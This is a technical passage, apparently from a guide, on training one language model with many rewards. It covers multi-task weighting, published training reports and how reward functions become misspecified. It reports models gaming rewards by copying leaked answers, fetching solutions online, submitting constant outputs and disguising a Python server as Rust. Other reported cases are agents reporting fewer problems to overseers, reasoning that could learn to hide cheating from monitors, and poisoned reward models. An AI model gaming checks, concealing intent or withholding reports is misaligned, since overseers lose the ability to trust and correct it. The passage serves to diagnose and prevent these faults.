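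5. **Change weights by large factors and measure the results separately.** Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 reveal more than 1, 0.9 and 0.8. For each run, compare accuracy, length and every other property with the starting model as well as with the other runs. Otherwise, a method can look like an improvement on AIME while making the model worse. Repeat the best two or three settings with different random seeds.

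6. **Consider adaptive weights if an easy reward still interferes with a hard one.** The best value of $\gamma$ was about 0.5 in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, and they chose 0.75 as a compromise in another, so it needs its own trial runs. Rewards for safety or legal requirements should keep fixed weights or a gate, because their average can be close to the maximum while the remaining failures are still unacceptable.

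## Training one model on many tasks with different rewards

Normalising and weighting reward components determines how rollouts are scored within one task. The company trains a single model on maths, coding and support chats, so it also has to choose how much each task influences the shared weights. If it doesn't, the scale of the rewards, the number of prompts and the difficulty of each task will determine that influence.

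Suppose a maths answer earns 0 or 1, a program earns one point for each of 20 tests it passes, and a judge scores support replies between 0 and 1. One group from each task might look like this:

| Task | Rewards in the group | Distance from the mean | Advantages under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1, 0, 0, 1 | ±0.5 | ±1 |
| Coding | 20, 0, 0, 20 | ±10 | ±1 |
| Support | 0.85, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85 | ±0.025 | ±1 |

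If the trainer only subtracted the mean, the coding group's advantages would be 20 times as large as those in maths and 400 times as large as those in support. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this difference in scale, so the company does not have to put its three rewards on a common scale. Variants of GRPO that skip the division do not remove the difference.

The division still magnifies noise in the judge's scores, such as the 0.05 difference between the support replies. The company also can't make support more important by multiplying its reward by ten, because the division cancels the factor. The company has to use more support prompts or put a larger weight on the support task's loss.

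Rollout length also affects how much each task influences training, because the gradient adds a term for every token. A coding session of 20,000 tokens can outweigh a chat of 200 unless the trainer averages over each rollout's length. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a paper from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on two models that read images and text, reports that averaging within each rollout gave more stable training than averaging over all tokens in the batch, with similar mean rewards.

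### Groups in which every rollout scores the same

When all rollouts in a group get the same reward, the group contributes nothing to the update, and some tasks produce many more of these groups than others. If a prompt has a success rate of $p$ and the trainer samples eight rollouts, the chance that all eight get the same reward is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is 66% at a success rate of either 5% or 95%.

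Suppose the model solves 95% of the company's maths problems but only 5% of its coding problems, where it gets credit only for passing every test. Suppose also that support scores always vary a little within a group. With 100 prompts per task, about 34 maths groups and 34 coding groups would provide a training signal, as would all 100 support groups. Support would then supply about 60% of the useful groups instead of a third, and would bring the judge's noise into training.

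The balance also shifts during training. In a pilot experiment for *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, the model answered over half of all prompts with more than 90% accuracy after 200 steps. The developers then generated extra groups and kept those with the most even split between right and wrong answers. The number of extra groups depends on how many groups in the last step had answers that were all right or all wrong. If 60% did, the system generates about 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as many groups as the batch needs. This keeps the number of useful groups steady, but it doesn't keep the tasks in proportion because it uses one rate for all the data.

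### Multi-Task GRPO

A good average can hide a neglected task. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, therefore set out to maximise the average reward over $K$ tasks while limiting the gap between any two:

$$\max_\theta \frac{1}{K} \sum_k J_k(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_k(\theta) - J_j(\theta)| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $J_k$ is the average reward on task $k$, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. For $\varepsilon = 0$, they work with a version that uses task weights $z_k$, which are at least zero and add up to 1:

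$$\max_\theta \min_z \sum_k z_k J_k(\theta)$$

The minimum puts all the weight on the task with the lowest reward, so the policy can gain only by improving its worst task.

Older methods of this kind give more weight to tasks with a high loss. That fails with GRPO, whose loss can be zero both when every rollout is wrong and when every rollout is right. Ramesh and colleagues use the rewards themselves instead. They then found that the weights collapsed onto whichever task was currently worst, so that one of their three tasks received almost no weight for long periods. To prevent this, they added a measure of recent progress. Each training step has four parts:

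1. A sampler builds a batch in which the tasks appear in proportion to their weights.
2. The trainer makes an ordinary GRPO update.
3. It measures each task's reward $J_k$ and its improvement $I_k$, the change in the task's GRPO objective produced by the update.
4. It combines the two into $s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k$, then raises the weight of tasks with a low $s_k$ and lowers the others.

The last part works on a number $\xi_k$ for each task, from which a softmax computes the weights:

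$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta z_k \Big( s_k - \sum_j z_j s_j \Big)$$

where $\beta$ is the step size. Suppose the company's three tasks start with equal weights. Maths has a reward of 0.9 and coding 0.3, while support is at 0.5. Coding has just improved by 0.1 and the others have not moved. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the values of $s_k$ are 0.18 for maths, 0.16 for coding and 0.10 for support, so only support gains weight. With $\lambda = 1$, they are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, and coding gains the most. A large $\lambda$ favours the worst task, while a small one favours tasks that have stalled.

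Uniform groups could distort the batch and undermine these weights, so the sampler sets a target number of useful groups for each task. It discards uniform groups and generates more until it reaches the targets or exhausts a fixed budget. To reduce the number of generation rounds, it starts by multiplying each task's weight by $1/(1-\rho_k)$, up to a cap, where $\rho_k$ is the task's recent share of uniform groups. In the example with easy maths and hard coding, if the tasks had equal weights, it would draw 43% of prompts from maths, 43% from coding and 14% from support. Getting 100 useful groups per task would take about 690 groups, compared with 300 if none were uniform.

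Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on three kinds of puzzle: reaching a target number by arithmetic, solving logic grids, and inferring a rule from examples. They compared their method with GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant that already discards uniform groups and samples replacements. In the three-task experiment, their method's accuracy on the worst task was at least 6 percentage points higher than any other method's, and its average accuracy was also higher. It also reached 50% on the worst task in half as many steps, although a step with resampling generates more rollouts than a plain GRPO step.

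With nine tasks (each puzzle at three difficulty levels), the highest setting of $\lambda$ raised worst-task accuracy by 16 points over GRPO and 6 over DAPO, but average accuracy was lower. Low settings improved accuracy on the hard tasks and reduced it on the easy ones. Since each task had 200 test problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The gain over GRPO is much larger than that, but the gain over DAPO is less certain.

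All of these puzzles have verifiable answers, so their rewards can reasonably be compared to find the worst task. The company's rewards are harder to compare. An average of 0.6 from the support judge might be excellent, while 0.6 in maths means that 40% of answers are wrong. Like SA-MRPO, the method can also keep directing effort to a task whose broken tests cap its reward. If a team knew each task's best achievable score, it could subtract that score before comparing tasks.

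### The Nemotron mixes

NVIDIA has published the most detailed series of recipes. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Its main reinforcement learning stage used 1.2 million rollouts and 21 verifiers, an average of about 57,000 rollouts per verifier. The DeepSeek-R1 reasoning run scored more than four times as many attempts in total. The training tasks cover maths with and without a Python tool, formal proofs, code, science, safety, chat, instruction following, long documents, puzzles and agent tasks.

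According to NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)*, training on all environments at once gave stable gains, while training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) This supports joint training even if a team cares mostly about one task, since the other tasks stop the model from losing what it already knew. In an earlier report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), multi-environment reinforcement learning matched or beat a model given much longer supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) in every domain tested.

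Later models in the series kept the single joint stage and made it larger. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses a batch size of 8,192 with 16 rollouts per prompt. It also profiles the rewards before training and presents agent tasks through many harnesses, so that the policy does not adapt to the quirks of one. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* also recommends large batches for mixed data. With 21 environments and only 64 prompts in a batch, each environment would get about three prompts per step, and the balance between tasks would vary randomly between updates.

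### Avalon's penalties and sampling rule

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained Avalon-M1-Mini on 147 environments, the most in any of these reports, starting from the same base model as Nemotron 3 Super. In most rollouts, a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialist agents, and all of them run on the same policy. The reward for a rollout is the sum of what its agents earn, and every token they wrote receives the same advantage.

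Some environments reward financial returns, while others reward the share of tests passed or the points scored in a game. Normalising rewards within groups of 16 handles most of these differences, and the trainer drops groups whose rewards don't vary. For environments about growing wealth, Zarov and colleagues replace the usual advantage with one based on logarithmic returns. This makes the policy more averse to ruin, but the advantage never falls below about −3.9 before scaling, however large the loss.

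Two penalties apply on top of each environment's own reward. A turn with a malformed tool call loses 0.1 points per token, and a step whose tool call raises an error loses 0.05 per token. If these penalties are included in the summed return, as the paper's formula suggests, a 50-token turn with a malformed call loses 5 points. That would outweigh solving a task worth 1 point but hardly matter in a game worth thousands, and normalising the summed reward cannot correct this.

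A third penalty avoids the problem. Each rollout has a budget for hiring specialists, and the penalty is the number of unused hires multiplied by a weight, which is set for each environment according to the scale of its rewards. A rollout that hires three specialists from a budget of eight loses five times the weight. A company that adds a shared length or formatting penalty to several tasks would similarly need to scale it to each task's rewards.

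Zarov and colleagues also mask some rollouts and tokens. In several environments where rewards can be negative, they leave out rollouts that received zero reward. If three rollouts lose money and a fourth does nothing, the fourth has the best score in its group, so without the mask the update would teach the policy to stay idle. Other masks cover long repetitions and tool calls misplaced in the reasoning. The policy causes these faults itself, but masking them prevents a successful rollout from reinforcing them. This matters when all the tokens of nine agents share one advantage.

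The choice of environments follows recent changes in reward. After each step, the trainer computes how far an environment's mean reward moved, in units of its recent standard deviation, and clips the result to the range from −6 to 6. It keeps a running average $g_i$ of these changes and samples environment $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(|g_i| / 0.1)}{\sum_j \exp(|g_j| / 0.1)}$$

An environment with $g_i = 0.2$ is about 7.4 times as likely to appear as one with a flat reward. Measuring changes in standard deviations makes a game with thousands of points comparable to a test scored 0 or 1. A new change enters the running average with a weight of only 0.007, so even the largest single jump multiplies the odds by about 1.5, and lasting trends affect the odds more than one lucky batch does. Because of the absolute value, environments with falling rewards also get more training.

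Avalon's rule and Multi-Task GRPO can treat the same task in opposite ways. If the company's coding reward stays at 0.3 for a hundred steps, Multi-Task GRPO gives coding more weight, while Avalon's rule samples it less. Coding should get more weight if the model has had too little practice at it, but less if the problems are too hard or the tests are broken. Avalon's rule also samples more from an environment whose reward is rising because the policy is exploiting a flaw. Zarov and colleagues had problems, including reward hacking, with nearly all of the public environments they used.

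Over 200 steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, with gains on 12 of them. These scores compare the start and end of one run, so they do not show how much the sampling rule or the penalties contributed. The model continued to refuse almost all harmful actions, but its agents became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three test scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training did not reward such reports, but they did not test this explanation.

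### A weak verifier in one domain

GLM-4.5V's training system has separate reward code for each domain, built on shared functions for tasks such as extracting an answer. The code is separate because the same output can be right in one domain and wrong in another. In maths, "43" and "43.0" are equal. In text recognition, the reward is 1 minus the number of character edits needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the longer string, so reading "43.0" as "43" earns 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

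| Domain | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maths | Numerical match within a tolerance; exact match or an LLM judge for other answers |
| Text recognition | Based on the number of character edits |
| Locating objects in images | Share of boxes that overlap the correct ones enough |
| Long documents | An LLM judge compares the meaning with the reference |
| Operating software | Correct action and position; exact or judged match for questions |

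Further checks penalise mixed languages and repetition in all domains. The developers used pilot runs to measure each domain's difficulty and room for improvement, then set the proportions of the mix accordingly. In one pilot, after more than 500 iterations with a poorly designed verifier, the model got a high reward for answering a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10".

The report claims that a weakness in the reward for one capability can collapse the whole training run. It supports this with curves from training with a carefully tuned verifier for science and maths and two weaker verifiers for miscellaneous questions about images. On questions about single images, the model adjusted its outputs to earn more reward without becoming more accurate. On questions about several images, it learned shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier. After step 150, the science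 reward stopped rising, the overall benchmark score fell, and scores on three science-related benchmarks dropped sharply.

The text calls this a collapse across all domains and attributes it to the multi-image verifier, but it describes the curves more mildly, with one reward levelling off and several scores declining. Two verifiers were weak in that run, and the curves don't show how much each one contributed. Isolating the cause would take a second run with only the multi-image verifier repaired, and the discussion of the reward system doesn't present one. Elsewhere, the report lists other causes of instability, including poor fine-tuning data and a bonus for varied outputs.

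Habits learned in one domain could still spread to others, since all of them train the same weights. If rewards from the company's support judge made the model vague, the maths verifier would discourage the habit by scoring vague answers zero. That might not be enough, since the tuned science verifier did not prevent the decline in the GLM run.

A separate experiment in the same report tested whether domains help one another. The developers trained the smaller, 9-billion-parameter model on each of four domains alone (science, text and charts, object location, and software operation) and on all four together. The joint run beat every single-domain run on science, text and charts, and general image questions, but not on object location or software operation. Each single-domain run used only as many examples as that domain had in the mix, so the joint run had more training in total, which may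 explain part of its lead.

Training on software operation alone improved every area tested, and the developers observed that the model mostly kept its skills outside the training domain. This conflicts with NVIDIA's warning about severe regressions, but the models, tasks and lengths of training all differ, so both observations may hold. A team planning a single-task run would have to test its model on other benchmarks to find out which applies.

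### Rewards chosen by agents

Writing and maintaining a reward for every domain takes work. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hands much of this work to language model agents, which choose or build a reward function for each query. The library of reward functions starts with one general reward model. For every query, an agent (GPT-5 by default) decides whether a function in the library fits. If none does, it can search Hugging Face for a small reward model and wrap it as a callable tool, or write a Python verifier, for example one that extracts a program and runs it on test cases. New functions enter the library after a check.

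Feng and colleagues trained two models on a mix of maths, coding, translation and chat, and compared several reward systems. These are average scores over nine benchmarks:

| Reward system | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| One Skywork reward model for everything | 23.5 | 29.3 |
| Rewards assigned to tasks by hand | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 as the judge for everything | 39.9 | 45.9 |
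| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

The paper's headline gains of 10.4% and 61.9% are relative to the untrained models. RLAR beat training with the GPT-5 judge by 1.8 and 1.3 points, using 24 million paid-model tokens instead of 120 million and 72 GPU hours instead of 288. GPT-5 also graded the chat benchmark and part of the translation score, which probably favours the models trained with GPT-5 as their judge. Two maths benchmarks account for about 63% of the average gain on Qwen, and some of that may come from learning where to write the answer.

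When a single reward model scores every task, the policy can carry a habit from one task to another. One maths dataset requires the answer in a box, and the other requires it after four hash marks. With each of three reward models, the Qwen policy learned to use the box everywhere, and its score on the second dataset fell from 32% to zero. Assigning rewards by hand avoided this on Qwen, but on Llama it left the average score below the untrained model's, so choosing a sensible reward for each task does not guarantee an improvement.

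To test the selection step alone, Feng and colleagues had an agent choose among 50 reward models for 400 comparisons of good and bad responses. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, the chosen model identified the good response 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 78.4% for a randomly chosen one. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5%. The agent's lead over the best single model was about 13 of the 400 comparisons.

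RLAR's agent selects reward models largely by their published descriptions, and Feng and colleagues warn that false or outdated claims could mislead it, a risk they call "readme hacking". RLAR checks a downloaded model by comparing the agent's description of the tool with the model's documentation, so a model with false documentation would pass. Someone who wanted to influence other people's training could publish a reward model with impressive claims and a hidden preference. Testing each candidate on a few hundred known examples would be a stronger check.

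Automatic selection also complicates the comparison of rollouts within a group. In the paper's formula, the agent's choice of reward function depends on the response as well as the query, so two rollouts for the same prompt could be scored by different functions. Their scores would then be on different scales, and the advantages would be meaningless. An implementation therefore has to use one reward function for the whole group.

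### Changing rewards between stages

Developers can also train on different rewards one after another. DeepSeek-R1's final stage, for example, added preference rewards only for its last 400 steps. Nemotron 3 Super went through three verifier stages that differed only in their data, which changed how often each verifier contributed. The developers then used RLHF to refine its conversation, according to NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-super-120b-a12b*. When preference rewards come last, the policy may lose some of what it learned from the verifiers.

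The newest model in the series drops this separation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses both verifiable and preference rewards in a single stage, routing each sample to its environment's verifier or reward model.

*CARE-RL* (2026) trains a model in separate stages, first on instruction following, then chat, then maths, and tries to limit how much each stage undoes earlier learning. After each stage, it records how the weights changed and extracts the main directions of that change. In later stages, it splits every proposed update into components along those directions and a remainder. It strengthens components that agree with the earlier learning, weakens those that would undo it, and leaves the remainder unchanged. This protects whatever the earlier stage taught, so a habit learned from a faulty chat reward would be harder to remove in the maths stage.

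*Avalon-M1* describes a more gradual change. Each rollout earns only the reward it collects before a time limit, which rises from two hours to just over five during training. A slow strategy that earned little early in training can therefore earn more later, even though the environments' scoring code stays the same.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which includes experiments on maths, web tasks and chat, compares joint and staged rewards. Replacing half of the maths prompts with chat prompts and scoring everything with one reward model kept the gains in maths and added most of the gains on open-ended tasks. When a verifier scored the maths half instead, the result on MATH500, a set of competition problems, improved. The paper also applied the two rewards in sequence, and it recommends joint training to get both kinds of improvement.

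## How flexible rewards come to be misspecified

A team that trains one model on many tasks has to write, download or generate a reward for each task, then connect the rewards through labels and settings. Each step can make the model learn something its designers did not want. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from the Avalon-M1 run, whose developers published a list of the faults they found in their 147 environments.

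### The number of rewards

Suppose each of 147 independently written rewards has a 2% chance of a serious defect. On average, about three will be defective, and the chance that at least one is defective is 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁷, or about 95%.

Sharing components concentrates these defects. If the 147 rewards rely on ten shared scorers, each with the same 2% risk, the chance of any defect falls to about 18%. But each defect then affects about 15 tasks, so the average number of faulty rewards is still about three. Sharing lowers that average only if engineers test the shared scorers better than they would have tested separate ones. Building each reward from several parts increases its risk of a defect. With three parts, each with a 2% risk, the chance that at least one is defective is 5.9%.

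The harm from a faulty reward also depends on how often the trainer samples the tasks that use it. Zarov and colleagues sampled tasks unevenly, whereas even sampling would have drawn less than 1% of the prompts from any one of the 147 environments. Within each environment, they ranked tasks by the size of the advantages in recent groups, and the top task was twice as likely to be sampled as the second. Advantages are largest when about half the rollouts in a group succeed. If half of them have found a loophole, the task moves up the ranking and the policy trains on that task more. Once every rollout uses the loophole, the rewards no longer differ and the task moves back down.

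### The Avalon audit

During the run, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, in addition to fixes in the software that the environments shared. They had already audited the environments before training, but they first noticed many kinds of fault in the policy's rollouts. The table gives the number of repositories with at least one fix of each kind:

| Fault | Typical form | Repositories |
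|---|---|---|
| Leaked references | Feedback, metadata or error messages contain the answer, the grading criteria or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Session failures | Crashes, stalls or memory limits end a rollout | 49 |
| Repeat grading | The environment grades the same attempt more than once | 48 |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | Wrong reference answers, wrong units, or tasks that no one can pass | 34 |
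| Early endings | An input that earns no grade ends the episode | 24 |
| Concurrency | Agents working in parallel interfere with shared files, counters or graders | 24 |
| Hidden results and false alarms | The environment blocks honest work or cuts off its result | 23 |
| Constant answers | The same answer every time earns much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program that the policy should write from scratch hands its work to an existing tool | 15 |
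| Recoverable solutions | The solution is available in files, version history or online, or the grader trusts files that the policy can change | 14 |
| Reward design | The reward grows with the number of tool calls, or losing earns as much as winning | 11 |
| LLM judge failures | The judge gives no verdict, times out or receives too much text | 11 |
| Task lists | Empty prompts, or tasks in an unstable order | 3 |
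| Lookup tables | The submitted program stores the outputs for public test inputs | 2 |

Leaked references alone affected 41% of the 147 environments, so the 2% in the calculation above is far too low if any leak counts as a serious defect. The categories overlap, so adding their counts does not give the number of faulty environments. Some rows also record faults other than misspecified rewards. For example, a crashed session wastes computing time, but it does not teach the policy anything wrong if the trainer drops that session. The counts do not measure how severe each fault was or how often the policy exploited it.

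Zarov and colleagues wrote most of the environments themselves, but the public ones they downloaded had similar faults. Some problems in R2E-Gym had no text, and 982 tasks in TMax-15K lacked a reference program they needed.

### Sound parts in an unsound whole

A composite reward can be faulty even if each of its parts measures what it should. One Avalon environment tested programs on valid and invalid cryptographic data and multiplied the two pass rates to get the reward. Both rates were accurate, and multiplying them gave no reward to a program that always returned the same verdict (1 × 0 = 0). But a program that guessed at random got 0.5 × 0.5, a quarter of the full credit. In a simulation, such a program would have scored about 12,200 points in total, eight times as many as a partial but genuine implementation.

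For tasks like this, Zarov and colleagues switched to a measure called Youden's J, which adds the two pass rates and subtracts 1:

$$J = p_{\text{valid}} + p_{\text{invalid}} - 1$$

A constant verdict now earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, a random one earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and a perfect program still earns 1.

Averaging correct checks can also go wrong when most cases have the same answer. In an environment for graphics software, 93% of the visible cases for one function expected it to report a failure. The three highest scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80% of each came from always reporting failure. The best honest program scored 0.37. In another environment, for programs that run WebAssembly code, printing an error every time earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result.

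The 0.3 floor in the weighted sum for code is a smaller case of the same problem. A reviewer could read the test scorer and the style scorer separately and find no mistake in either. To find the fault, the reviewer would have to work out the total reward a useless program would receive.

### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

A composite reward usually covers only some of what its designers want, so it is a *proxy* for a true reward that no one has written down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

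$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average total rewards of a policy under the true reward and the proxy. A change from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then looks like an improvement on the proxy but makes the true result worse.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy reward gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks one choice of rooms above another that the true reward ranks higher. If it gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2). In this house, leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe roughly when their total value to the owner is no more than that of any single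 room included.

This safety depends on the robot choosing a fixed set of rooms. If it can also act at random, the first proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. A policy that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both, so it has the higher proxy reward even though it is worse for the owner.

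Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on a policy's average reward being a linear function of its *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two linear functions increase in the same direction or one is constant, some small change in the visit counts raises one and lowers the other. The result also holds for the set of nearly optimal policies, because that set still allows small changes in every direction.

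The result for a finite list of policies is more encouraging, since a useful proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's condition to require that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, any proxy that distinguishes them must either match that ranking, which makes it equivalent, or reverse it, which makes it hackable.

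The discouraging theorem does not apply exactly to language models, even though they choose tokens at random. It assumes a set of policies that can vary freely in every direction, but a model has far fewer weights than there are texts it could be asked to continue. Skalse and colleagues leave such intermediate sets of policies partly unresolved. They also describe their definition as arguably too strict, because it counts reversals even between behaviours that training would never reach, which means a hackable reward may never lead to hacking.

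*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different definition of reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a 2024 definition that starts with a proxy correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if fully optimising it produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy is the model before training, the proxy is hackable if fully optimising it would make the model worse, as measured by the true reward.

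According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested hand-written proxy rewards in nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some cases the true reward first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Skalse and colleagues also report a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that includes only some of the features people care about can make the true reward arbitrarily low. A company that carefully scores its support model on accuracy, speed and tone may therefore still get a bad model if it omits privacy.

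### Labels, fallbacks and timeouts

Separate rewards need code that selects and runs the right one, and mistakes in that code may not stop training. A misspelled label can raise an error, but a valid label on the wrong prompt does not. If the company labels a support chat as maths, the answer checker probably gives every reply zero, so the group has no effect and the prompt is wasted. If it labels a maths problem as support, the judge may reward a polite wrong answer, which trains the policy towards such answers.

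Default settings can cause similar mistakes. As Ding explains, verl uses its own reward function if an engineer does not supply one. This suits the datasets that function was written for, but a team that forgets the setting may get scores from a function it never chose. If a batch already contains reward model scores, verl's simplest reward manager returns them without calling the scoring function, so a team that expected both a reward model and a verifier may be training on only the reward model.

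The manager has an optional time limit for each scoring call. When a call exceeds the limit, verl prints a message identifying the data source, records a reward of 0.0 and continues. In the training data, this zero looks the same as a zero for a wrong answer. Suppose four rollouts all solve a maths problem, but the checker takes too long to compare one correct but complicated expression with the reference. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. Without the timeout, all four would have scored 1, and their advantages would have been zero. The timeout therefore discourages complicated expressions even when they are correct.

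LLM judges are another source of false zeros. In an example by Ding, the scoring function reads a whole number from the last paragraph of the judge's reply and returns 0 if it cannot. The judge can write at most 4,096 tokens, so a long assessment could hit the limit before reaching a verdict. If the judge's scale runs from 1 to 5, the response being judged then scores below the legitimate minimum. Zarov and colleagues, who fixed failures of LLM judges in 11 repositories, warn that false zeros correlate with behaviour and therefore push the policy in a particular direction instead of averaging out as noise.

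In OpenEnv's tutorial, Hugging Face gives code a test score of 0 if the environment reports no tests, which is a reasonable way to avoid dividing by zero. But if a loading error removes the tests, a program that compiles still passes the first gate and reaches the weighted sum, where only the style score varies. Training would then reward the coding model for its use of blank lines, even though the reward code works as written. OpenEnv also never calls the final scoring code of an episode-level reward if the environment doesn't mark the episode as finished.

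A fallback can disable a safeguard as well as a score. In several Avalon environments, the policy has to write a program from scratch, and one grader was supposed to run the program in isolation, without access to other tools. The isolation software did not work with the sandbox's permissions, so the grader ran the program without isolation and reported no problem. Zarov and colleagues discovered this when a supposed Rust program turned out to run a Python server.

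### Answers that reach the policy

An agent environment returns text to the policy as well as a reward to the trainer, and the text can contain the answer. Leaked references were the most common fault in the Avalon audit. Zarov and colleagues traced most of them to information meant to be helpful, such as feedback after a failed attempt, metadata attached to a tool's result, or an error message that allowed the agent to try again. In SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of software repair tasks, every failed submission returned the name and status of each hidden test.

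Modular rewards make it easier to leak scoring information to the policy because they produce more detail than a single score. An engineer who wants each component's result from a remote environment for diagnosis might add it to the observation. If the policy also receives that observation, it can use the results as hints.

The answer can also be somewhere else in the environment. In a public release of coding tasks from Xiaomi's MiMo project, the sandbox's version history still contained the reference implementation for 519 of 2,698 tasks. Even after Zarov and colleagues removed later versions from the history of another collection, the model obtained the code or its published fix over the network in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The reward correctly recorded that the tests passed, but in those sessions it mostly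 rewarded finding the solution rather than writing it.

A model asked to forecast a past event may remember the result. In a cricket-betting environment, the policy won 61.8% of its bets, while a well-calibrated market would imply 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the model having learned the outcomes of old matches from its pre-training text. Changing the feedback would not remove that advantage.

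### Reward code that reads too much

Information can also pass from the policy to the reward in ways designers did not intend. Some graders in the Avalon audit relied on files that the policy could change. For example, one test runner read its result from a file that an agent could write to, so the grade no longer depended only on the tests.

A less obvious case is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. verl's simplest manager passes the whole response, including any reasoning, to the scoring function. The manager also deletes special tokens, so if a model marks the end of its reasoning with one, the function may be unable to tell where the answer begins. This may not matter for a checker that looks for a number in a box, but an LLM judge may score the reasoning along with the answer.

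Developers sometimes score reasoning on purpose, as with the language reward for DeepSeek-R1, but doing so by accident can make a model harder to supervise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor when its intention to cheat appears in its chain of thought. Suppose the company's judge gives low scores to coding attempts that mention cheating the tests. The policy can then earn a higher reward either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. In the second case, the company loses the evidence it would have used to find the problem.

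A reward computed from only the final answer also changes the reasoning, because every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. But it does not separately penalize the policy for stating openly in its reasoning what it is doing. A team could lose this protection without editing any reward code, for example by writing a judge prompt for a model with no visible reasoning and later switching to one that reasons at length. The scoring function would still run and return a number, but the judge would now see the reasoning as well as the answer, which the prompt's author had not planned for.

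### Reusing a component on another task

A reusable component carries assumptions about the task it was written for. In the three-room house, a proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally is safe for a robot that chooses a fixed set of rooms. The same proxy becomes hackable in a house with a garage, which the owner also values at 1, because the robot can now do more useful work that the proxy doesn't reward. Cleaning the kitchen and garage earns a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 0, while cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both.

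New tools can have the same effect on language models. A judge that reads only a support model's replies may be good enough if the model can only write, but not if it can also issue refunds.

The Avalon run reused environments with up to nine agents working together on one task, and in 24 repositories the agents interfered with one another through shared files, counters or graders. An environment that scores a single agent correctly can therefore misgrade a group doing the same work.

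In another environment, the policy had to work out which starting chemicals could produce a given molecule. The reward was the answer's structural similarity to the true starting chemicals. Similarity is a common way to compare molecules, but a product usually shares most of its structure with the chemicals that form it. Although the reward measured similarity accurately, submitting the product as its own starting material, which involves no chemistry, scored 0.67, while genuine but wrong attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

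Test suites have a similar limit. They check whether software behaves correctly, which is usually what a customer wants. In the 15 repositories with delegation faults, the task also required the policy to write the software itself, which passing the tests did not establish. Zarov and colleagues added checks on the source code and how it was built, but these were not fully reusable either. Their Rust checks depend on a compiler setting that forbids unsafe code. OCaml has no such setting, so OCaml programs needed different checks.

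Reward models can fail in the same way when a team applies them to new tasks. *Correlated Proxies* notes that rewards learned from human data often generalise poorly to behaviour outside their training data. A preference model trained on short chats may give confident scores to long technical reports, and the scores don't indicate that the reports are unlike its training data.

### One reward for training and evaluation

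If a team evaluates its model with the same Rubric object it used for training, as Hugging Face recommends, the evaluation has all the same faults as the reward.

Suppose training raises the share of coding problems that the company's model really solves from 30% to 40%. The model also learns a trick that passes the tests on one in five of the problems it cannot solve, which adds another 12 points. The training reward shows 52%, and so does an evaluation on new problems with the same scorer, while a scorer without the flaw would show 40%. Testing on new problems can show that the model did not memorise the old ones, but it cannot reveal a trick that works on both.

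Sharing the code also hides a decline in the true reward. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern in which the true reward rises and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. If the company chooses checkpoints by the proxy, it may keep the latest and worst one.

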